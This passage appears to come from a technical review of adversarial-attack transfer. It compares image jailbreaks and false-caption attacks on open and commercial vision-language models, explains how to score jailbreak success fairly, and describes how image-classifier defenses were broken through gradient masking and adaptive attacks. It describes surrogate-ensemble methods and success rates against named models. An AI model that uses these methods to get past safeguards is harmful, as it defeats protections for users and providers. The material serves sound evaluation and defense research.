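One closely related model resisted even the attack optimized against the ensemble of eight. Its developers first trained the projector alone, with the language model fixed, and then trained both together, while the developers of the other models trained both together from the start. The extra stage in effect gives the projector different starting weights, so Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that transfer depends on how the projector passes the encoder's output to the language model.

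They also suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A 512 by 512 pixel image can take about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ forms, compared with roughly $10^{100}$ for a 20-token suffix, so a search can easily find an image that works only on the surrogate models. This may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on classifiers often transfer even though a budget of 16/255 still allows roughly $10^{200{,}000}$ versions of a photograph.

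Niu and colleagues had earlier reported image jailbreaks that did transfer. They counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and they did not report success rates without the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same target model one of Niu's published example requests without any image, and it produced almost the same harmful answer.

### Photographs that GPT-4o misdescribed

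Liu and colleagues, who measured how targeted attacks on classifiers improve with more surrogates, also attacked commercial vision-language models. Their surrogates were 12 CLIP image encoders, with no projector or language model attached. They altered each photograph to move its embeddings towards those of a picture of a chosen object. Each commercial model then described the altered photograph, and a GPT model judged whether the description mentioned that object.

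| Chosen object | GPT-4o, budget 8/255 | GPT-4o, budget 16/255 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16/255 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58% | 99% | 91% | 92% |
| Bird | 56% | 97% | 80% | 83% |
| Ship | 57% | 91% | 79% | 82% |
| Deer | 40% | 89% | 74% | 82% |
| Car | 22% | 52% | 42% | 50% |

Success on GPT-4o exceeded 90% for three of the five objects, and only at the larger budget of 16/255. The average over all five was 86% at that budget and 47% at 8/255. The scoring rule was generous because it counted any description that mentioned the object, even one that also mentioned the original subject. Under a stricter rule, which rejected any image the judge found badly distorted, success at 8/255 was still above 30% for most objects.

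These are high rates for targeted attacks on unseen commercial models. Schaeffer and colleagues could change the image far more freely and could use the whole surrogate model, yet got almost no transfer.

### Two networks that compute the same function

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Isha Gupta and colleagues, including Schaeffer, proposed that attacks on a model's input can transfer because models trained on similar data respond similarly to the same input. In their explanation, attacks on a model's internal representations transfer only if the two models' internal coordinates match.

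They prove this for a simple case. Let a network turn an input $x$ into $H$ internal numbers, $\phi(x)$, and compute its output as a weighted sum of them:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Build a second network by rotating the first one's internal numbers with a matrix $Q$ and adjusting the weights to compensate:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w$$

The rotations cancel, so the output is the same for every input:

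$$\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w^{\top} Q\, Q^{-1} \phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

If an attacker changes the input from $x$ to $x + \delta$, both outputs change by the same amount, so the attack transfers perfectly.

Now suppose the attacker adds $\delta$ to the internal numbers instead. The first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$, but the second's changes by $\tilde w \cdot \delta = w \cdot (Q\delta)$. For example, let $\phi(x) = (3, 1)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, so the first network's output is 3. A quarter turn gives the second network internal numbers $(1, -3)$ and weights $(0, -1)$, so its output is also 3. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the internal numbers of both networks raises the first output to 4 and leaves the second at 3.

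To find out how much of an attack usually survives, suppose the attacker can add a vector of fixed length. The best choice for the first network points along $w$. The transfer ratio, which is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first, is then

$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy. If $Q$ is a random rotation, the rotated copy points in a random direction, and $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's $H$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/H$. When $H$ is large, a single coordinate follows nearly a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{H}$. The average size of such a variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, which gives

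$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

Several language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have $H = 4096$. The standard deviation of $R$ is then 1/64, or 0.0156, and its average size is about 0.012. This means that on average about 1.2% of the attack's effect carries over to the second network, and half the time the attack pushes that network the wrong way.

By Gupta and colleagues' formula, the average size of the effect is inversely proportional to the square root of $H$, so four times as many dimensions halve it. They describe the effect as shrinking exponentially as $H$ grows, but only the chance of substantial transfer falls exponentially. With 4,096 dimensions, the probability that $R$ reaches 0.1 in either direction is less than three in a billion.

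The proof doesn't settle whether image attacks transfer, because pixels are an input that the user supplies. If two vision-language models computed the same function of pixels and text, every image jailbreak would transfer perfectly between them. Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real input of a language model with an encoder attached, and that a picture acts more like a change to the model's internal activations. Whether they are right depends on how differently real projectors map the same picture.

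### From classifiers to vision-language models

Gupta and colleagues first trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the other classifiers as on the surrogates. Perturbations of middle-layer or late-layer activations rarely transferred, while those of first-layer activations sometimes did. That fits the theory, since the networks have had little chance to diverge by the first layer.

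Their attacks on language models' activations used soft prompts and almost never transferred. A soft prompt is a list of vectors that an attacker inserts among the model's token vectors, without choosing any words. They built soft prompts of 80 vectors on eight models and tried them on other models with vectors of the same length.

They then fine-tuned one Llama model on three datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred well among these. The average cosine similarity between two copies' activations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Centered kernel alignment, the similarity measure that Wertheizer and colleagues used to study suffixes, separated the two groups much less clearly, with scores above 0.99 for the related copies and from about 0.4 to 0.99 for the independent models. Rotating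 a model's activations doesn't change this measure, so testers need a measure that compares the coordinates themselves to predict whether an attack on activations will transfer.

The experiment on 16 vision-language models is less convincing. Gupta and colleagues used GCG to build adversarial suffixes on two surrogate models at a time, then tested them on the other 14. Success ranged from 0% to 100% within a single attack, and was usually higher on models that shared a language model with the surrogates. They gave the models no images, so the results mainly confirm that suffixes can transfer between language models, some of which are closely related.

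In a last, more direct test of the projector, Gupta and colleagues started from its output for a picture and altered that output, using only the language model behind it. These attacks did transfer to other vision-language models, which suggests that the projectors stop ordinary image jailbreaks from transferring. An outside attacker couldn't use this method against a hosted model, because its users can upload pictures but can't insert projector outputs.

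Gupta and colleagues studied only models with a separate encoder and projector. They note that most of the largest commercial models instead learn to process images and text together. Another team had also found poor transfer between models trained this way, where a projector can't be the reason.

### Is it easier to change what a model sees?

The distinction between inputs and representations can't resolve the conflict by itself, because both Liu and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues altered pixels. But Liu and colleagues wanted a false description of one photograph, while Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one image that would get models to answer many harmful requests. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that successful image attacks often had narrower goals than theirs, and that it is unclear which difference matters most.

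Transfer probably doesn't fail mainly because refusals are harder to change than descriptions. If it did, removing the safety training should have helped. But Schaeffer and colleagues found no more transfer when the language models had no safety training, and such models took about as many steps to jailbreak as the others.

A better explanation considers both the attack's goal and where the image lands in the embedding space. Developers train every projector on ordinary pictures, so two projectors have to lead to similar descriptions when the encoder detects a cat, but their training doesn't make them agree about encoder outputs that no ordinary picture produces. Liu and colleagues pushed photographs towards the embedding of a real object, where models agree. With more surrogates, their perturbations also came to look more like the object. An unrestricted search for a jailbreak can end at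 any encoder output, including those that each projector handles differently. On this view, a false description transfers because it uses what the models have learned in common, and an image jailbreak should transfer if it does too.

There is now some evidence that a jailbreak image built on one model can work on others. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) built one image using only Qwen2-VL-7B and tested it on five other open models. They used measures to reduce overfitting, including random transformations similar to input diversity, and rewarded answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording.

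| Set of harmful requests | Average on five other models, no attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 41% | 71% |
| AdvBench | 6% | 52% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 35% | 59% |

The attack also reworded the requests, so the image accounts for only part of the increase. On AdvBench, the new wording alone got harmful answers from one target, a LLaVA model, 91% of the time. On three other targets, the wording alone succeeded about 4% of the time on average, and adding the image raised this to 46%. This substantial transfer from a single surrogate shows that Schaeffer and colleagues' failures were partly due to their attack method.

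These results resemble those on image classifiers. Removing the restrictions on the image raised success on SafeBench from 82% to 90% on the surrogate, but lowered average success on four other models from 72% to 52%. The restrictions also made patterns resembling letters appear in the image. Cui and colleagues suggest that these patterns transfer because many vision-language models learn to read text in pictures.

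None of these studies changes only the attack's goal. A direct test would use the same surrogates, targets and budget for both kinds of attack, and would include Schaeffer and colleagues' pair of models whose projectors were trained differently. If false descriptions transferred between those two models and jailbreaks still didn't, the likely reason would be that the models agree about ordinary pictures. Until someone runs that test, a tester should test the two goals separately. A varied set of image encoders is a reasonable choice of surrogates for false descriptions, while a surrogate for jailbreaks should match the target's projector and training as closely as possible.

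### Commercial models in 2026

Attacks that make a model describe an image falsely still transfer to current commercial models. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 photographs, each towards a different picture, using five surrogates, three of them CLIP encoders, and a budget of 16/255. The target model captioned each altered photograph and the picture it was altered towards. GPT-4o rated how similar the two captions were, and a score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success. The table shows their tests from August 2026.

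| Target | Better of two earlier attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Jia and colleagues also report an average of 75.0% on six slightly older commercial models, compared with 66.7% on these five. But they chose some of the attack's settings by trying them on those six models, so that wasn't a strict transfer test. The August results are the better guide to what an attacker without access to the target could achieve.

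An older attack can make newer models look safer than they are. A 2025 method had succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. In Jia and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.5, it succeeded only 28.5% of the time, while the new attack succeeded 69.6% of the time. The earlier figure may rest on different surrogates and scoring, but both attacks on GPT-5.5 used the same surrogates, photographs and budget.

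Whether newer models resist these attacks better depends on the provider and the task. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69% on Claude 4.6 and 77% on Claude 4.7. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a picture matched a text, and found that the small GPT-5 models resisted transferred attacks better than the small GPT-4.1 models.

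The reported success rate depends heavily on the threshold for success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) gives results for a similar attack with the required similarity raised to 0.9. The attack then succeeded 3.8% of the time on GPT-5.4, 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. At a threshold of 0.9, the captions must be nearly the same, which is more than an attacker needs to mislead someone about what a picture shows. The lower threshold accepts captions that share the main subject but may differ in many other ways.

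Image jailbreaks have had less success on commercial models under strict transfer. Cui and colleagues' image and wording raised the average rate of harmful answers from 20% to 32% on three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their test requests left out the most harmful topics. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports higher rates on larger models, 42% on GPT-5.6 and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its method assumes that the attacker has seen how the target responds to other jailbreak images.

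## Scoring transfer fairly

Jiang and Chen ran MI-FGSM with two code libraries, using one adversarially trained surrogate to attack Swin-B. The attack succeeded 68.6% of the time with one library and 42.2% with the other. The libraries have different default step counts, step sizes and image processing. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader comparing them would see a 26-point difference between supposedly identical attacks.

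Tests of language models have even more hidden settings. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out that libraries can differ in how they divide text into tokens, format a conversation and compress a model's weights.

### Averages that include the surrogates

An attack nearly always fools the models it was built on, so including them in an average raises the figure without adding evidence of transfer. For example, the average column in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers 13 models, including four that the ensemble attacks use as surrogates. The last column of this table leaves out those four convolutional networks.

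| Ensemble attack and goal | All 13 models | Other nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Basic ensemble, any wrong class | 66.8% | 52.2% |
| Basic ensemble, chosen class | 26.2% | 0.3% |
| SVRE, chosen class | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| MBA, chosen class | 40.5% | 24.5% |

For targeted attacks, counting successes on the surrogates makes the basic ensemble seem far better than SVRE. Almost all of the basic ensemble's successes are on its own surrogates, and SVRE does better on the other models.

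If a published table has a few columns near 100%, much lower ones beside them, and a single average at the end, that average may include the surrogates. Reporting the surrogates separately fixes this. A model used to choose the attack's settings isn't a fair target either. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tuned each attack on one group of models and then repeated the comparison on 15 others.

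### Weak baselines and unequal compute

Li and colleagues built TA-Bench, a benchmark that covers more than 30 attacks. Some of these attacks compute many gradients per step. Variance tuning, for instance, computes 20 on randomly altered copies of the image. The researchers gave a plain attack the same kind of random noise and the same number of gradients, averaged the gradients, and found that it did better than variance tuning. The plain attack also beat IR and TAIG when the researchers matched the computation in the same way. Most of the benefit of these methods probably came from averaging rather than from the ideas their inventors had emphasized.

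A baseline can also be too weak when the computation is equal. The next table compares three ways of preparing a ResNet-50 surrogate, first with I-FGSM and then with a stronger attack that combines momentum with four kinds of random change to the image. The success rates are averages over nine targets, calculated from the benchmark's results.

| Surrogate | With I-FGSM | With the stronger attack |
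|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 64.3% |
| RFA (adversarial training) | 52.5% | 57.0% |
| DRA (fine-tuning) | 51.5% | 48.9% |
| MoreBayesian (several sampled versions) | 36.6% | 72.9% |

With the stronger attack, RFA is worse than an ordinary surrogate, although someone who saw only the I-FGSM results would choose it. This may be partly because one of the four random changes is input diversity, which Jiang and Chen found to be harmful with adversarially trained surrogates. MoreBayesian is Li and colleagues' own method, so its results call for some caution, but it did best of the ensemble attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark too, where it is called MBA.

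*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 23 attacks against 11 defenses and found problems with earlier evaluations. Related work found that the original input diversity method beat all its successors by a wide margin when every method was allowed the same number of image copies. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which doesn't equalize the copies, many later methods easily beat the original.

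A fair results table lists how many gradients each attack computes and includes a strong, standard attack allowed the same number. For text attacks, the limit should also cover search steps and calls to any helper model.

### Real files, real preprocessing and current weights

In experiments, researchers often give a classifier fractional pixel values that they never saved as an image, but a real attacker has to upload a file. Saving the image as a PNG rounds each value to a whole number, so a change of 0.4 on the 0-to-255 scale disappears, and JPEG compression also discards fine detail. Wang and colleagues recommend saving every image before testing it. Rounding should matter most for attacks that look for the smallest possible change, and much less for those that change most pixels by 16 levels.

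Deployed classifiers also resize and crop their inputs. When Li and colleagues restored this step, the average success rate of I-FGSM fell from 13.8% to 12.2%, a drop of only 1.6 points but more than a tenth of the successes.

Results tables rarely show either omission, so a reader has to check the description of the method. They also rarely show which weights a model used. "ResNet-50" names a design, and a popular library has replaced its ResNet weights with more robust versions trained with stronger data augmentation. A study that uses the old weights may make an attack look more effective than it would be against the current ones. Wang and colleagues recommend the current weights, but whichever version a study uses, its table should identify it exactly.

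### Which images count

Jiang and Chen describe three ways to choose which images count toward a success rate. A researcher can count all the images, only those that the target classifies correctly before the attack, or only those that both the surrogate and the target classify correctly.

Suppose a target gets a share $e$ of unaltered images wrong, and still gets them wrong after the attack. If the attack fools the target on a share $a$ of the remaining images, the success rate over all images is

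$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all}} = e + (1-e)\,a$$

With $e = 0.2$ and $a = 0.3$, the rate is 44% over all images but 30% over those that the target classified correctly before the attack. An attack that did nothing would score 20% by the first measure and zero by the second.

Counting all images shrinks the measured difference between two attacks, because both get credit for images the target misclassifies even without an attack. In Jiang and Chen's experiment, input diversity lowered success on ConvNeXt-B by 16.2 points over all images and by 19.0 points over those the model classified correctly. Wang and colleagues count all images, while Li and colleagues selected 5,000 that all ten of their main models classified correctly, so the two papers' success rates aren't directly comparable. The simplest remedy is to report the target's error rate without an attack.

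### Uncertainty over images and over targets

Testing more images gives a more precise success rate for the targets in the study, but it doesn't show how much other targets differ from them. Those differences can be large. GAPF, an attack in TA-Bench that trains a network to generate perturbations, fooled VGG-19 93.8% of the time and the transformer DeiT-B 13.9% of the time.

Suppose that true success rates vary between targets with standard deviation $\sigma_T$, and that a researcher tests $M$ randomly chosen targets on $N$ separate images each. If the average success rate is $p$, the standard error of the measured average is roughly

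$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{M} + \frac{p(1-p)}{MN}}$$

With $\sigma_T = 0.15$, $p = 0.5$, four targets and 1,000 images per target, the second term alone gives an error of 0.8 points, and adding the first term raises it to 7.5. Using a hundred times as many images leaves the error at 7.5 points, while using 16 targets halves it to about 3.8.

Jiang and Chen calculated both kinds of uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the result. When they resampled images, the harm from input diversity with their adversarially trained surrogate ranged from 6.1 points on Inception-v3 (95% interval 4.2 to 8.1) to 19.0 on ConvNeXt-B (16.4 to 21.6). These intervals are far apart, so the targets do differ. When they resampled the four targets instead, the average harm was 12.1 points, with an interval from 7.2 to 16.9. This wider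 interval is the relevant one for a claim about classifiers in general, though four targets are too few to make it reliable.

Many studies report only how much results vary between runs with different random seeds. This measures the randomness of the attack itself, not the variation across images or targets. Testing many similar attacks on the same images also provides less evidence than it seems to. Jiang and Chen estimated that ten attacks in one of their comparisons provided only as much evidence as four or five independent ones.

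### What counts as a successful jailbreak

The easiest way to score a jailbreak is to search the response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count the attack as successful if none appear.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models, using 50 harmful requests and three scoring methods. The table gives averages over the three models for four of the attacks.

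| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training text | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| GCG suffixes | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks by the first two methods and the worst by the third. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier scored translation much higher than the StrongREJECT criteria did and fictional scenarios much lower, so it isn't consistently more lenient or stricter.

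The third column uses rules from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). A judge model decides whether the response is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that doesn't refuse but is as vague and unconvincing as possible. An answer rated 4 and 5 for specificity and convincingness scores 0.875. Nguyen and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success.

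Scoring the usefulness of answers matters because jailbreaks can make them worse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reports two experiments in which rewriting prompts with jailbreak methods significantly reduced a model's ability to respond to them. An attack can therefore transfer, in that the target stops refusing, and still give the attacker an answer of little use.

The StrongREJECT judge agreed with people more closely than several other automated judges did. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that it performed consistently well on two datasets. But Nguyen and colleagues applied its rules with a different model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy they did not check systematically. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive prompts, so its scoring may have favored the persuasion attack. Phrase matching is still the main measure in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction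 and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), which also uses a judge model.

### Judge errors matter most when transfer is rare

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. If a judge recognizes a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of failures, the expected reported rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show how a judge can create an apparent difference between models. In its example, two models have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time for both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other.

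When the true rate is low, as it often is in transfer tests, false positives can make up most of the reported successes. If $\alpha$ is 2%, $t$ is 90% and $f$ is 5%, the reported rate is 6.7%, and almost three-quarters of the reported successes are false. The same judge would be adequate on the surrogate, where most attacks work. Testers should have people check a sample of responses from each target, including ones the judge scored as failures, to estimate $t$ and $f$. They can then solve the formula for $\alpha$.

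*Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows how much judges can disagree when jailbreak rates are low. One judge counted 4.4% of 12 million responses as jailbreaks, and another counted 0.3%. Only 0.12% were counted by both, so the first judge did not count most of the jailbreaks the second one found.

### Requests that need no attack

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Without any jailbreak, Llama 2 7B had answered 31% of them and Vicuna 7B had answered 52%. Some of the requests were plainly harmless, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. The researchers judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

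In a table, the signs of this problem are a high rate in the "no attack" row or no such row at all. A tester can count only requests that the target refuses without an attack, just as image researchers count only images that the target classifies correctly. One refusal doesn't show that the target consistently refuses a request, because a chatbot's output is partly random and it may answer the next time.

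Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times, unchanged and with ordinary sampling settings. With one response per request, no request had succeeded under either phrase matching or the StrongREJECT criteria. With 100, every request had at least one response without a refusal phrase, and half had one that met the StrongREJECT criteria. One of the researchers, reading informally, put that last figure at about 42%. The fair baseline for an attack that gets 100 tries is therefore the plain request with 100 tries.

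### One try or many

Suppose a tester takes 25 suffixes from a surrogate and tries each on 100 requests to the target. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, about 250 of the 2,500 attempts work. The tester could report a transfer rate of 10%. But if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one suffix works on a given request is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{25} = 0.928$$

The tester could therefore also report that the attack transferred on 92.8% of requests. Both statements describe the same results, but the first suggests that a suffix seldom transfers, and the second suggests that the target is almost defenseless.

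| Success rate of each attempt | At least one success in 25 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 39.7% |
| 10% | 92.8% |
| 20% | 99.6% |

Counting a success whenever any of 25 independent attempts works hides large differences between surrogates. Doubling the success rate per attempt from 10% to 20% raises the reported rate by less than 7 points. This scoring also amplifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. If no attempt works but the judge wrongly accepts 2% of responses, the reported rate is 39.7%.

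Converting between the average success rate per suffix and the share of requests where at least one suffix worked requires the individual results, because attempts are rarely independent. If the same ten requests out of 100 were vulnerable to every suffix and the rest to none, both figures would be 10%. Zou and colleagues got their highest figures for commercial chatbots by counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked.

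The success rate per attempt is better for comparing surrogates, or for an attacker who must choose a suffix in advance. The chance that at least one of the 25 suffixes works suits an attacker who can try them all and recognize which one worked, but that attacker is already querying the target repeatedly.

An attack can win a comparison because it gets more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for GCG, but the study counted 392 responses per request for its own attack and only one for GCG. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that rewords requests beat one based on fictional scenarios by 64% to 32%. When they limited both to five candidate responses, the fictional scenarios won by 66% to 16%. The limit also left the rewording attack with fewer starting points, so the number of responses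 may not explain the whole reversal.

Scoring a single response per prompt may miss an attack that usually works or catch one that rarely does. Angell and colleagues scored ten responses to each prompt, then used the average score to measure a jailbreak's strength and the highest score to measure whether it can succeed at all. A prompt with nine scores of 0 and one of 1 has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. Reporting both scores would prevent much of the confusion.

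### Objectives that anyone can measure

Schwinn and colleagues argue that researchers should stop trying to measure every aspect of harmfulness in each study. They suggest narrower tests that a program can score, such as whether a model uses a slur when told to. They also propose training a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers would then know that a successful input exists, as Carlini and colleagues did in their tests on GPT-2, so they could attribute a failed attack to a weak search.

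They acknowledge that such tests may miss what matters in practice. For example, people discovered that just putting a request in the past tense could jailbreak many leading models, which a narrow automated test would probably have missed.

The hidden-key test can measure the strength of a search, but it can't measure how well the results transfer if developers choose each model's hidden input separately. In that case, there is no reason to expect an input found on one model to work on another. Prompt injection is a better fit for measuring transfer, because a program can score it and the same injection can work on many agents.

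Clear objectives don't help if a provider updates the target during the study. Schwinn and colleagues note that some commercial models became resistant to Zou and colleagues' suffixes soon after publication, and outsiders can't tell whether the models improved or the providers added a filter. Schwinn and colleagues want providers to offer researchers fixed versions for guaranteed periods. Until then, a tester can record the date and version, alternate between competing attacks rather than finish one before starting the next, and repeat a few attacks at the end to check whether the target has changed. Saving every response also lets others rescore it with a better judge.

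### A checklist for reading a transfer rate

- Does the average leave out every model that the researchers used to build or tune the attack?
- How often does the target fail without an attack, given the same number of tries?
- Is the rate a share of attempts, or of images or requests with at least one success? How many tries did each get?
- Did the competing attacks have equal computation, and was one of them a strong standard method?
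- Who or what judged success, and did people check its accuracy on this particular target?
- How many different targets did the researchers test, and does the stated uncertainty cover the differences between them?
- Which exact version of the target did they test, when, and with files or text that a real user could send?

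## Defenses of image classifiers that failed and that held

An attack can have a low success rate against a defended classifier because the defense removed a weakness, or because it only made the weakness harder to find. Much of the research on defenses since 2017 has been about telling these two cases apart. Papers on defenses usually report accuracy under attack, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. When both rates are calculated over all images, this is 100% minus the attack success rate.

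### Gradient masking

A defense masks gradients if it denies the attacker useful gradients without fixing the classifier's mistakes. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe a simple case in which an otherwise undefended classifier rounds its scores very finely. The rounding hardly changes the labels, but a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded scores the same, so the gradient is zero and I-FGSM has no direction to step in. Nearly every adversarial example for the original classifier still works. An attacker can build one on a copy without the rounding, or on any similar surrogate, and transfer it.

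*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The defenses' developers had argued, without a formal proof, that their methods withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Some included a step like rounding, some changed the image or the network at random, and some ran a chain of computations so long that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

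Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partly. When a step in a defense had no usable gradient, they ran the defense normally but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They averaged the gradient over many random draws when a defense used randomness.

### Transfer tests as a check

A transferred attack exposed gradient masking in thermometer encoding, a defense that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The jumps between levels have no gradient. The developers combined this encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack with a budget of about 8/255. Adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model lowered the accuracy to 67%.

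A white-box attacker can also use transferred images, so the true white-box accuracy could not have been above 67%. The white-box attack must have been failing for some reason other than the classifier's robustness. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth ramp in place of the encoding's jumps and brought the accuracy down to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50%, so the encoding had made the classifier less robust.

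A transferred attack that beats a white-box one is among five warning signs of masking that they list. The others are:

- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack on the model whose gradients both use. (FGSM often beats I-FGSM on a *different* model, which is normal.)
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still doesn't reach 100% success.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
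- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Athalye and colleagues cautioned that these signs might miss some cases. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers nevertheless began to treat a defense as proven if it showed none of them. They studied defenses that inject random noise into the network and concluded that a checklist of these signs can't settle whether such a defense masks its gradients.

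A failed transfer attack doesn't prove that a defense works. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest numbers in each layer's output and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which numbers are kept, so the loss jumps and its gradient is nearly useless to an attacker. The developers tested the defense with transferred attacks, arguing that an independently trained copy of the target gives the strongest black-box attack. They reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of the image at each step of their attack, and the accuracy fell to 0.16%.

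They add that even the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so these attacks typically can't disprove a claim of less than about 50% accuracy. To refute a claim of 40% accuracy under attack, for example, a transferred attack has to fool the classifier on more than 60% of the images. Transfer methods have improved since 2020, so the 50% figure is probably out of date, but modest claims are still harder to disprove this way.

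### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one designed after the defense is complete, with knowledge of how it works. Almost no developers tested their defenses this way in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether this testing had made new defenses robust, Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and circumvented them all.

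The Odds Are Odd is a defense that tries to detect adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. It adds noise to an image and checks whether the class scores shift unusually. This easily catches existing attacks, because they produce images that are either barely misclassified or misclassified with abnormal confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead adjusted each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. The developers had reported a 71.4% detection rate. Against the new attack, the rate was 17% with one source of noise and 10% with ten, and it fell to zero once the attack also accounted for the noise.

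The attacks in "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" were mostly simpler than the ones the defenses' developers had tried, and used known tools. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses, and the paper concludes that adaptive testing cannot be automated. It claims that the evidence for the defenses was worthless, but not that the ideas behind them are.

A classifier's measured accuracy also depends on how testers combine the results of several attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on half of the images, but on different halves. Either attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, while an attacker who tries both reduces it to zero. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as safe only if every attack fails on it, which matches a developer's claim that no attack within the budget works.

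### Cleaning the image first

Many defenses alter the image before it reaches the classifier, hoping to remove the perturbation. Three of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke work in this way:

| Defense | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image | over 60% (best versions) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
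| PixelDefend (moves the image towards a more probable one) | 46% | 9% |

Random resizing and padding failed as a defense, even though its developers had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues broke it by averaging gradients over a sample of those choices at each step, which is close to what attackers do when they use input diversity.

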